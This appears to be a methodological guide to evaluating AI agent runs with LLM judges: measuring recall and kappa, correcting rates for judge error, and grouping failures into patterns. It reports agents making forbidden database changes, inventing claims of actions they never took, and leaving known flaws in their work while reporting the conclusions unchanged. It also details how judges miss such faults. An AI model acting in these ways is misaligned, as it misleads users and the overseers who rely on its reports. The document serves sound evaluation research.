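Four common measures come from this table:

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the runs with the behaviour that the judge flags | 45/50 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of the runs without the behaviour that the judge flags | 95/950 = 10% |
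| Precision | Share of the flagged runs that really have the behaviour | 45/140 = 32% |
| Agreement, or accuracy | Share of all runs on which the judge and the people agree | 900/1,000 = 90% |

Precision is low because the behaviour is so rare that even a 10% false-alarm rate produces more false flags than real ones.

Agreement can flatter a judge. One that never flagged anything would agree with the people on 95% of these runs, more than the judge in the table. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

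κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The people flag 5% of runs and the judge flags 14%, so by chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 82.4% of runs. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) = 0.43. The judge that never flags anything gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is, so kappas from different studies are hard to compare. If half the runs had the behaviour, the judge in the table would score 0.80 with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

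### Consistent but wrong

Running a judge twice on the same traces measures its consistency without human labels, but a judge can give the same wrong answer every time.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how consistent and how correct a judge was on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent talks to a customer of an airline or a shop, follows a written policy and can change records in a database. Im collected 2,160 runs and had GPT-4.1 mini read each conversation twice, without the policy or the correct result. It gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 98.2% of the time. The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one, and the judge agreed with that score on only 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

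The benchmark's scoring could have been wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand for whether the agent had handled the task correctly. When the runs were weighted to represent the full set, the judge agreed with their labels in 58.4% of runs, and the benchmark agreed with them in 81.8%. Marking every run as a pass without reading it would have agreed with their labels in 56.8%. These figures imply a kappa of only about 0.05 for the judge.

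In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change it should have refused. One agent, for example, cancelled a reservation that didn't qualify for cancellation, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 runs when it saw a shortened conversation. It passed 10 when Im gave it the full conversation, and all 11 when Im added the policy.

A simple rule without a language model caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The comparison is a little unfair, since the rule uses the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and the judge never saw that key. The rule also ignores what the change was. The annotators found 53 runs in which the agent wrongly changed the data, wrongly left it unchanged, or made the wrong change. The rule caught 24 of these, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger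 judge, caught 34 without seeing the policy. It makes sense to use code for what code can check and a judge for the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. Adding the policy to its prompt made it stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. It then caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect.

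*PROBE* (2026), a paper on policy violations by tool-using agents, reports another judge that was too strict. Its judge found violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. The judge missed only four of the 42 real violations, a recall of 90%, but it raised false alarms in 121 of the other 165 cases. Newer models can be just as strict. Two GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in all ten successful runs that Shen and colleagues mixed in with one agent's failures.

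People don't always agree about policy violations either. Im and the second annotator had a kappa of 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but only 0.31 on whether it had followed the policy, even after they met to agree on a criterion. A judge can't show high accuracy on policy violations when the labels it is measured against are this uncertain.

### Recall without detection

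A judge can get high recall just by flagging a lot of runs. Hadi Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* experiment shows how badly this can mislead. A script played a customer-support agent that handled refund requests without mistakes. Software then copied these runs and put one fault into each copy, such as a refund issued without first checking that the customer was entitled to it. For four of the six types of fault, the agent's final reply to the customer was the same in the faulty copy as in the original.

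A small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of these four fault types they contained. The judge could not have detected any of the faults, because it received identical text for each faulty run and its clean original, so these rates are not evidence of moderate recall.

The remedy is to subtract the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty runs. The result was zero for all four types, so the judge's apparent recall only reflected how readily it flagged different kinds of request. It flagged 13 of 17 faultless full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs that involved an expired return window, a non-refundable item or someone else's order. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four types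 fell to between 20% and 26%, although the judge's input hadn't changed.

The same model did far better when it saw every step and had to check each one, flagging all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. The instruction to check each step made a difference for only two of the four fault types. When the judge saw every step but was asked to assess only the reply, it still caught all 100 runs that skipped the entitlement check or refunded the wrong amount. But it caught only 32 of the 50 runs that looked up an invented product code and 6 of the 50 that called the wrong tool. Asking the judge to check each step is an easy way to catch faults like these last two, which did not affect the refund.

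The step-by-step judge also missed faults because it rarely compared the reply with the evidence. In one fault type, the agent ended its reply with an invented promise or claim, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run. The judge flagged one wording all eight times but the other three in only one of 42 runs. A majority vote over three readings took three times as long and didn't help, because the readings mostly shared the same mistakes. For 32 of the 42 invented claims that the vote missed, none of the three readings had flagged the run.

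A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its 99% recall is misleading on its own because the model also flagged every clean run.

Nobody has to label inserted faults, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi also let a language model handle 60 requests itself. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of these runs, and the step-by-step judge flagged only six of those 13, plus four of the other 47. The checker can't detect two of the six fault types, so some of those four flags may be correct. The seven runs that the judge missed all ended early with a reply that sounded like a resolution.

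### More evidence or a better procedure?

Some failures leave no sign in the text a judge normally reads. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 runs in which agents carried out research projects, from the first idea to a written report. In one run, a model gave the work full marks even though the report described a robustness check, on 30 items from one text and 14 from another, that did not exist in the agent's code.

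Three experts labelled 50 of these runs for 45 possible failure patterns, and after five rounds of work on the definitions they reached a kappa of 0.85 with one another. Fei and colleagues then compared two judges with the experts:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to Claude Opus 5, with the transcript only | 70.2% | 63.5% | 84.6% | 0.53 |
| An agent with the code, logs, data files and reports | 85.4% | 80.7% | 92.1% | 0.75 |

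Accuracy makes the single call look better than it is. Judging from the figures, a given pattern was present about a quarter of the time, so a judge that reported no failures at all would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

Fei and colleagues conclude that judges need access to the files an agent produces. That is plausible, but their better judge had other advantages. It could run code, it followed a rubric for each stage of the research, and it had nine rules against mistakes seen in earlier rounds of labelling. Software also rejected its weaker analyses and made it try again. The comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. Both judges may also do worse on other runs, because the experts refined the pattern definitions on the same 50 runs used to test the judges.

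Missing evidence can also cause false alarms. Im also tested a model that had to approve each change to the database before the agent made it. In one run, the model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation that the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of a tool output, and the model received only the first 800 characters.

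A more elaborate procedure doesn't reliably help when the judge already has the evidence. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 Android agent runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and the highest score came from a simple method that showed the judge the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots. This method beat the five purpose-built methods with three of the models and came within 1.2 percentage points of the best with the other two. The annotators agreed with one another 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences, so there may be little room to improve on 90.9%.

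The model also affected which mistakes the judges made. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five purpose-built methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes marked as failures, often because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures marked as successes, for instance because the judge ignored a condition such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot. All five models are fairly old by late-2026 standards, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. A newer model could still lean towards either kind of error, and a researcher can't tell which without checking.

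### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A researcher who knows how often a judge errs can correct its counts, even without knowing which labels are wrong. Let *p* be the true share of runs with the behaviour, *R* the judge's recall and *F* its false-alarm rate. The share of runs the judge flags, *q*, is the real cases it catches plus its false alarms:

*q* = *R* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

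*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

The judge in the first table has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and the behaviour occurs in 5% of runs. The judge therefore flags 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14, or 14% of runs. The correction gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true rate.

Statisticians have used this formula for medical tests since 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges and point out that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For example, the judge above would report a behaviour that occurs in 80% of runs as occurring in 74%.

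The correction fixes the rate but doesn't change which runs are flagged. Of the 140 runs the judge flagged, 95 are false alarms, so anyone who picks an example from the list has to read its trace first.

The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because *R* and *F* are estimated from a limited number of hand labels. Suppose the researcher labels 200 random runs, ten of which have the behaviour. Even if the judge reads an unlimited number of further runs, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Counting the behaviour in the 200 labelled runs, without using the judge, would give a margin of about 3 points. The judge would be worth using here only if it raised fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the corrected rate would have a margin of about 2 points.

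Weak judges make this much worse because the formula divides every error by *R* − *F*. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of that difference, so halving the difference quadruples the variance.

### How unequal errors create a false finding

Researchers who compare failed and passed runs mostly care about the difference between two rates. As an earlier example showed, a judge that raises more false alarms in failed runs can create a difference where none exists. A researcher who knows the judge's recall and false-alarm rates can calculate this false difference and remove it.

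Suppose agents ignored a warning in 20% of failed runs and 20% of passed runs, so the behaviour has no connection with failure. The judge catches 90% of the real cases in both groups. But a failed run gives it more to be suspicious of, so its false-alarm rate is 20% there and 5% on passed runs:

| | Failed runs | Passed runs |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Real cases flagged | 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% |
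| False alarms | 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% | 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% |
| Total flagged | 34% | 22% |

A researcher would conclude that ignoring warnings is associated with failure. With 200 runs in each group, a standard significance test would put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance below 1%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports the same problem in simulations and with real judges, where tests on uncorrected judge scores too often find differences that don't exist.

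The correction removes the false gap only if the researcher uses separate error rates for each group. The corrected rate is then (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 20% for the failed runs and (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20% for the passed runs. If the researcher uses the average false-alarm rate of 12.5% for both groups, the corrected rates are 28% and 12%, and the false gap grows from 12 points to more than 15.

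In practice, judges' errors differ between groups. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied chatbots answering questions about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of 288 answers across six ways of wording the conversation. The scorer's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the wording, although some of that spread could be chance because there were so few answers per wording. On a separate set of 300 matched cases, one wording produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than another by the scorer's labels, but only 2.3 points more by the reference rater's labels, and that smaller difference could have been zero. The reference rater was also a language model, so these figures measure disagreement between two models.

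In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges decide whether code changes fixed real bugs, and compared their verdicts with test results. The changes came from 35 versions of an agent that shared a scaffold but mostly ran different models. The share of failed fixes that one judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted ranged from 2% for one version to 69% for another. All three judges tended to accept more of the failed fixes from stronger versions, even on the same tasks. When Li corrected each new version's score using the error rates measured on the previous version, the average error in comparisons between the two rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

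One of Li's cases shows that a judge can reverse a comparison without misreading the runs. On retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the benchmark's measure, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The policy for these tasks forbids agents to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o broke it less often, but the benchmark only checks the final state of the database. The judge cited the rule in almost a third of its reasons for rejecting Claude's successful runs. In those cases, it may well have been right about what happened, but it was assessing compliance with a rule that the benchmark doesn't check.

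Crayton compared wordings and Li compared agents, but neither measured how often a judge wrongly reports a behaviour in failed runs compared with passed ones. A large difference would not be surprising, because many failed traces end in an error message or a failed test, and Brown and colleagues showed that a claim about the outcome can easily sway a judge.

### Validating a judge by hand

A judge's published accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on other agents, tasks and behaviours, so researchers need to check the judge on their own runs. They need to include passed runs, because they can't tell from failures alone how often the judge would report the same fault in a successful run.

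1. Draw random samples of failed and passed runs from the same tasks. Include runs that the judge didn't flag, and leave out any that helped to write the rubric.
2. Have two people label each run without seeing the judge's answer and, where possible, without knowing the outcome. Calculate their kappa. If it is low, the definition needs work before anyone tests the judge.
3. Calculate recall and the false-alarm rate separately for failed and passed runs.
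4. Correct each group's rate with that group's own figures, and include the uncertainty from the hand labels.
5. Repeat the check after any change to the rubric, the judge model or the agents.

Labeling only the difficult cases gives misleading accuracy rates, although those cases reveal the most about how a judge goes wrong. When Crayton deliberately included many hard answers, the scorer's precision was 68%, compared with 87% in a balanced sample.

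Oversampling flagged runs for labelling causes a different problem, because the estimate of recall then depends almost entirely on the unflagged runs. Suppose a judge has flagged 140 of 1,000 runs, and a researcher labels 70 of the flagged runs and 70 of the others. If 22 of the 70 labelled flagged runs have the behaviour, there are probably about 44 real cases among all 140. If none of the 70 labelled unflagged runs has it, recall appears to be 100%. If one does, it represents about 12 missed cases among the 860 unflagged runs, and the estimate drops to 78%.

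A researcher needs about 75 runs without the behaviour in each group to detect a difference in false-alarm rates as large as the one in the warning example (20% versus 5%). Suppose the researcher labels 100 failed and 100 passed runs and finds the behaviour in 20 of each. Among the remaining 80 in each group, the judge wrongly flags 16 failures and four passes. The corrected rates are 20% for both groups, so the apparent link with failure disappears. But the difference between the corrected rates still has a margin of error of about 12 points, however many more runs the judge reads. The researcher can therefore conclude from these 200 labels that the judge's gap can't be trusted, but can't rule out a smaller real difference.

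## How are thousands of explanations reduced to a few failure patterns?

A judge's explanation covers a single run. A developer with 2,000 failed runs can't act on 2,000 explanations and needs a short list of failure patterns with a count for each. In its instructions for Docent, Transluce asks for patterns that are prevalent (common in the data) and actionable (specific enough to give a developer a clear next step). These aims conflict because a pattern that covers every failure, such as "the agent made a mistake", suggests no remedy, while "the agent searched `access.log.2.gz` with `grep`" suggests an exact one but covers only one task.

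The usual procedure starts with broad groups and narrows them:

1. A judge reads each failed run and writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
2. A single model call reads all the explanations, which a query has gathered into one prompt, and proposes a few named groups with definitions.
3. A judge returns to every run and assigns it to one or more of those groups, or to "other". In Docent, a script can make the proposed names the only answers the judge may give.
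4. The researcher repeats steps 2 and 3 inside the largest groups until each pattern is common and specific enough to fix.

### Eight explanations

Suppose a judge has explained eight failed runs from five tasks:

| Run | Task | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Count log errors | Searched a compressed log as plain text and counted zero errors in it |
| B | Count log errors | Used `grep` on the compressed log and believed the empty result |
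| C | Count log errors | Accepted zero matches from the compressed log, then saved the answer in the wrong folder |
| D | Total regional sales | Misspelt a region in a database query, got no rows and reported zero sales |
| E | Set up a web server | Used port 8000 although the instructions asked for 8080 |
| F | Clean a customer list | Saved a spreadsheet although the instructions asked for a CSV file |
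| G | Set up a web server | Changed a setting but didn't check that the server had loaded it |
| H | Compile a program | Spent the whole time limit installing packages |

A model that reads only these explanations might propose three groups: "trusted a result without checking it" (A, B, C, D and G), "ignored a detail of the instructions" (E and F) and "ran out of time" (H).

A judge then rereads the eight traces with these names and definitions, and can give a run more than one label. Run C also ignored a detail of the instructions by saving its answer in the wrong folder. In run F, the agent looked for duplicate customers with a faulty command, found none and assumed there were none, a fault that the run's explanation left out. The eight runs now have ten labels, split six, three and one across the three groups.

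"Trusted a result without checking it" is too vague to act on, so the researcher regroups the six runs in that category. In five of them (A, B, C, D and F), the agent took an empty result to mean that there was nothing to find, while in G it assumed that a change had taken effect. A developer can address the empty results, for example by telling the agent that whenever a search finds nothing, it should try the same search on text that should match. Splitting the five runs further would produce "searched a compressed file as plain text" (A, B and C), which is more specific but occurs in only one task, so it makes sense to stop before that split.

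*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar procedure to 3,211 failed runs in which several agents debated a question. A model gave each run three to eight short tags with evidence, then sorted the tags into six broad categories the researchers had chosen in advance. Software clustered the tags that fitted none of the six, to find missing categories. Any label with more than 600 entries went through another round of grouping.

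Their results show why broad categories need splitting. Failures to recover from or correct an error occurred in 94.9% of the failed runs, but a category that broad gives a developer little to act on. To check that the finer labels covered enough, Pitre and colleagues had annotators describe the faults in 200 runs before seeing the labels. Of the faults they described, 93.4% fitted one of the finer labels.

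### Why assign every run in a second pass?

The first grouping uses only summaries, so it can name the failure patterns but not count them reliably. An open explanation covers whatever the judge found most important and may omit a fault that was present, as in run F. In the second pass, the judge answers the same question about every run, so a missing label means the judge looked for the pattern and didn't find it. Sorting the explanations instead of rereading the traces would take less compute, but it would also have missed the fault in run F.

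A pattern worth naming may still be rare. When Fei and colleagues labelled 800 research runs for 45 patterns, one pattern occurred in a single run and another in three.

Asking one call for both the groups and their sizes gives unstable answers. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, tested this on 1,000 customer-support records rather than agent runs. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 three questions about the main themes, ten times each, and measured theme churn:

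churn = 1 − 2*M* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂)

Here *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of themes in two answers, and *M* is the number they share. Churn averaged 0.765 when one call read all the records, which is roughly the churn between two lists of five themes that share only one. Churn was slightly worse, at 0.841, when the records were split among ten calls and the results combined.

Churn fell to 0.104 when the model had a stored list of themes and a stored label for each record. The counts for matching themes never changed, as expected, because the model looked up the same labels each time. The experiment didn't repeat the labelling, but it is still a good reason to settle the list of themes and label the runs before asking for totals.

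Calling an LLM judge on every run can be expensive. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper system that turns the text of each step in a run into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and clusters steps with similar embeddings. This can cover millions of steps, but steps with similar wording don't necessarily share a fault, and Dar notes that long blocks of code can distort the clusters. A language model can instead apply a written definition to the steps, but it has to reread them whenever the definition changes.

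### Fixed lists: MAST and the AutoResearch patterns

A researcher can skip the first grouping and use a taxonomy, a ready-made list of defined categories. The best-known early example is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, for systems in which several agents divide a task and send one another messages. To build it, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts study 150 traces and derive categories from what they saw. The result was 14 failure modes in three categories:

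| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | Stopping too early, approving wrong output |

The annotators tested the definitions in three rounds of five traces each, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions, and reached a kappa of 0.88. A later round on systems that hadn't contributed to the list gave 0.79, which is probably a better guide to how well other annotators would agree, although both figures come from few traces. OpenAI's o1 model, acting as the judge, had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts when its prompt included examples and 0.58 without them. A judge's prompt should therefore include examples along with the taxonomy's definitions.

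Experts also derived a more recent list, the 45 patterns of the AutoResearch study, from traces. Fei and colleagues arranged the patterns by the stage of research at which the failure appears, such as retrieval or writing, and by four supposed root causes. The most common pattern, in 660 of the 800 runs, was that an agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work, wrote it down and then reported its conclusion unchanged. This pattern would be hard to express in MAST's terms, since the agent's verification was correct but had no effect.

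### When does a fixed list stop fitting?

A fixed list of failure categories lets researchers compare agents and studies, but some may not apply to a new system. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, don't arise in teams where each agent keeps its own context. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) notes that several other modes require communication between agents. An agent that works alone will never show those failures, so a low count of them doesn't mean it is better.

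Some of MAST's creators have since built AdaMAST, which generates a list of failure categories from a system's own traces. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, report that lists for six kinds of task had an average overlap of 0.14 (the categories two lists share, divided by all the categories in either). When they translated the lists into general failure families, the overlap rose to 0.50. Much of the difference between the lists is therefore in the detail. Some of it may also arise because a model that builds a list twice from the same traces won't produce identical lists.

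They also compared AdaMAST's generated list with the handwritten categories of TRAIL, a collection of agent traces labelled by experts. Four language models labelled 117 TRAIL traces with each list, using the same prompts. Their agreement with the experts (kappa) on broad areas of failure was 0.682 with the generated list and 0.516 with TRAIL's own, so a handwritten list isn't automatically easier for a judge to apply.

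AdaMAST's practical advantage over MAST looks small. In one experiment, an agent repairing software paused to check its work against a list of known failures. It solved 70% of 50 tasks with the AdaMAST list and 68% with the MAST list, a difference of one task. When it reflected freely without a list, it solved 60%.

To compare two models, a researcher can build an open list from both models' failures together, freeze it and apply it to every run. Separate lists would make the models look different merely because the grouping step produced different names. A growing share of runs labelled "other" suggests that the list is out of date. Dar warns that an old taxonomy can misrepresent new data because agents' behaviour changes over time.

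### Agentic CLEAR: system, component and trace

Developers can't tell from even a specific failure pattern which part of a complex agent to repair. IBM's Agentic CLEAR tool therefore groups failures by component as well as across the whole system. In *Agentic CLEAR*, Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026) explain that a judge first criticises each model call, then the whole trace, and also checks the run against success criteria that it wrote from the task description. The tool then groups these criticisms and links each issue to the steps or traces it came from.

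On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps, one system-level issue was that the agent stopped before finishing the main task, such as sending an email. At the component level, the part that divides a job into subtasks was leaving out the final action, which is a much easier problem to fix.

Yehudai and colleagues tested the issues against the human labels in TRAIL, using the 12 categories that concern reasoning and planning. A language model matched each issue to the categories, the researchers checked the matches, and they then compared the predicted categories with the human labels for each trace. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect match:

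| Method | F1 over all labels | F1 averaged over categories |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic CLEAR with GPT-5 | 0.497 | 0.459 |
| Always predict the four commonest categories | 0.459 | 0.199 |
| Random, weighted by frequency | 0.342 | 0.288 |

Over all labels, the tool scored only slightly higher than a rule that doesn't use the traces. Its advantage came from the rarer categories, which the rule leaves out. These scores include partial matches between issues and categories. When only full matches count, the tool's scores fall to 0.467 and 0.368.

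A second test measured how well the judge's overall score for a trace separated successful runs from failed ones, using the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With GPT-5 as the judge, the probability was 0.890 on AppWorld but only 0.554 on airline customer service. The issues are therefore useful for finding possible patterns, but their frequencies need checking before anyone relies on them.

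### Do the same groups come back?

The model used to analyze the runs affects the resulting failure groups. In Yehudai and colleagues' tests on the same agents' runs, the open model OSS-120B described broad operational problems, such as redundant searches, while GPT-5 more often described specific errors of logic or verification.

Repeating the grouping with the same model also changes the result. *AgentGrad* (2026) had a language model group the same pieces of written feedback five times and measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. The index was 0.515 on one benchmark and 0.412 on another, so many items that shared a group in one attempt must have been separated in another.

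The themes may be more stable than the assignment of explanations to them. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) generated a taxonomy of models' reasoning habits five times, with a different random seed each time. The habits fell into 17 clusters, of which 11 appeared in at least four of the five attempts and one appeared only once. Reasoning habits are a different kind of material, so the comparison with *AgentGrad* is loose, but the result is consistent with using the first grouping only to name the themes.

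The list of failure patterns also depends on which runs are sampled. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built lists from three separate samples of runs for each combination of dataset and model. Lists from the same combination resembled one another more than lists from different combinations. On three other datasets, a language model judged that their lists covered 74% to 91% of the failure types human experts had identified.

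The AutoTraceGT system reads batches of traces until two successive batches add almost no new categories. This is a better stopping rule than an arbitrary sample size. However, the system tends to merge new categories into old ones rather than add them, which may be part of why the list stops growing.

The researcher can check the failure patterns by randomly splitting the failed runs into two halves, building a list of patterns from each with slightly different prompts, and seeing which patterns appear in both. A pattern that appears in only one half needs more evidence, but it may still be real, since rare faults can easily fall on one side. The researcher can then finalize a combined list and assign all the runs to its patterns.

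### Several faults, one symptom

Most failed runs contain more than one fault. Fei and colleagues' judge assigned 12,712 labels to 800 runs, or about 16 per run. Agents noticed a flaw and left it uncorrected in 82.5% of runs, but this failure made up only 5.2% of the labels, so a chart of label shares would make it look minor. Label shares also depend on how finely the list divides each kind of failure. The share of runs is easier to interpret, although the percentages add up to more than 100%.

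Forcing the judge to choose one main fault gives a tidy total but makes the labels less reliable. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators chose a primary category for each failed run from four based on MAST, and their kappa was only 0.62. It is better to let the judge mark every fault that applies and, if a main fault is needed, record it separately.

A group can also contain runs that look alike but failed for different reasons. In an example from Cemri, Pan and colleagues, an agent may lack a fact because another agent withheld it, because the first agent ignored the message, or because the system lost part of the conversation. Each cause needs a different fix. A group labeled "ran out of time" has the same problem, since the cause could be a bad plan, a slow network or an unreasonable limit.

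Calling a group of patterns a root cause doesn't solve this. The AutoResearch taxonomy assigns each pattern to exactly one of four root causes, so a run's label determines its supposed cause. Fei and colleagues attribute nearly all the failures to the lack of a "metacognitive loop" in which an agent checks and revises its own work, but this is an interpretation of the patterns that the counts don't test.

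Names that describe observable behaviour are safer because a reader can check them against a trace. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate, used a rule against vague labels such as "verification" and produced names like `moved_without_confirming_layout`. A well-named pattern may still be harmless. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates.

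### Counting tasks as well as runs

A few tasks can dominate a list, especially if agents attempted them many times. The eight invented runs show how much the choice of count matters:

| Pattern | Failed runs | Tasks affected | Average share per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took an empty result for a real zero | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Ignored a detail of the instructions | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 37% |
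| Searched a compressed file as plain text | 3 of 8 | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The last two patterns occur in the same number of runs, but ignored instructions affect three tasks and the other pattern affects only one. A developer who wants the agent to do better on new tasks should probably address the ignored instructions first.

The number of tasks affected is also a biased measure, because a task with 50 failed runs has more chances to show a pattern than a task with one. To correct for this, the last column gives the pattern's share of failed runs in each task, averaged over all tasks. For the ignored instructions, the shares are one in three for the log task, one in two for the web server, 100% for the customer list and zero for the other two tasks, which average to 37%. With so few failures per task, this average is very uncertain and is best reported alongside the raw counts.

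In real data too, groups often correspond closely to types of task. *The Collaboration Tax* uses 16 groups because that was the smallest number at which a single family of tasks dominated each group. Its themes therefore describe kinds of task as much as kinds of failure. Yehudai and colleagues compared two agents that ran the same model on the same benchmark and found largely the same issues in both, which suggests that the issues depended more on the benchmark than on the agents' design.

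A last check is to remove the task that contributes most to a pattern and count again. Without the log task, the empty-result pattern still occurs in two of the five remaining runs, but the search of compressed files occurs in none.

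## How can a suspected cause be tested by counting?

A suspected cause of failure can be just as common in successful runs as in failed ones. An LLM judge that compares a failed run with a successful one may not reveal this, since it is likely to report a difference even when there is no valid one. Transluce therefore recommends such comparisons only for proposing hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, the researcher has to turn it into something a judge or a program can measure in each run separately, then count how often it occurs in failed and successful runs of the same tasks.

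The proposals seem to be more reliable when the two sets of outputs differ more. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) measured the accuracy of differences that a language model had proposed between two other models. Average accuracy was above 87% when one model had been fine-tuned to behave differently. It was 63.4% between versions of Google's Gemini, and the paper attributes the lower figure to subtler or more context-dependent differences. A developer who wants to know why a new version of a model does slightly worse than the last one is probably making a comparison more like the Gemini one.

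### From a leading question to a measurement

The question of whether a new model explores less before it edits already contains the expected answer. A researcher can rewrite it, like other leading questions, as a measurement on each run:

| Leading question | Measurement on each run |
|---|---|
| Does the new model explore less before it edits? | At which step did the agent first change a file? Give a number or "never". |
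| How did the failed agent neglect testing? | Did the agent run a test after its last edit? Answer "yes" or "no". |
| Why did the failed agent trust the empty search result? | Did any search return nothing? If so, did the agent check the file in another way? Answer "no empty search", "checked" or "did not check". |

The rewritten questions don't mention the model or the outcome, and the judge gets the same wording for every run. The trace also has to contain the answer. Transluce notes that models are more likely to make up an answer when the question depends on data outside the collection or on details of the researcher's own computers. For example, a judge can't tell from most traces whether the agent or the server caused a slow command.

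The "no empty search" answer matters because an agent can only mishandle an empty result if it gets one. Suppose 40 of 100 failed runs and 20 of 100 passed runs contain an empty search, and in each group half of those agents don't check the empty result. Over all runs, the mistake appears in 20% of failures and 10% of passes, so it seems to be associated with failure. But among the runs with an empty search, the mistake appears in 50% of both groups. The failed runs had more empty searches, perhaps because they were longer, and the researcher should investigate that difference instead.

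### The GPT-5.1 Codex regression

Transluce's documentation applies this kind of investigation to the case mentioned earlier, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than the older GPT-5 Codex with the same scaffold. It suggests prompting a coding agent to find the tasks on which GPT-5.1 Codex scores lower on average, compare the newer model's failed runs on those tasks with the older model's successful ones, and analyse whether avoiding the failures mattered to the successes.

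Transluce says the last part is meant to check whether the failure modes "actually account for the score gap". A language model can't reliably determine this by only reading the traces. The check requires a count that includes the tasks on which the newer model did equally well or better. Suppose the newer model loses 12 points on some tasks and gains 5.5 on others, for a net loss of 6.5. A failure pattern that explains 6.5 of the 12 lost points matches the size of the whole gap but explains only about half of the losses.

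Transluce's summary on the 3Blue1Brown site attributes the regression to timeouts rather than performance, with the newer model timing out in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. The summary adds that Terminal-Bench's system prompt never mentions the time limit. If both models had the same prompt, that omission can't explain the difference by itself, but the newer model may have needed the warning more.

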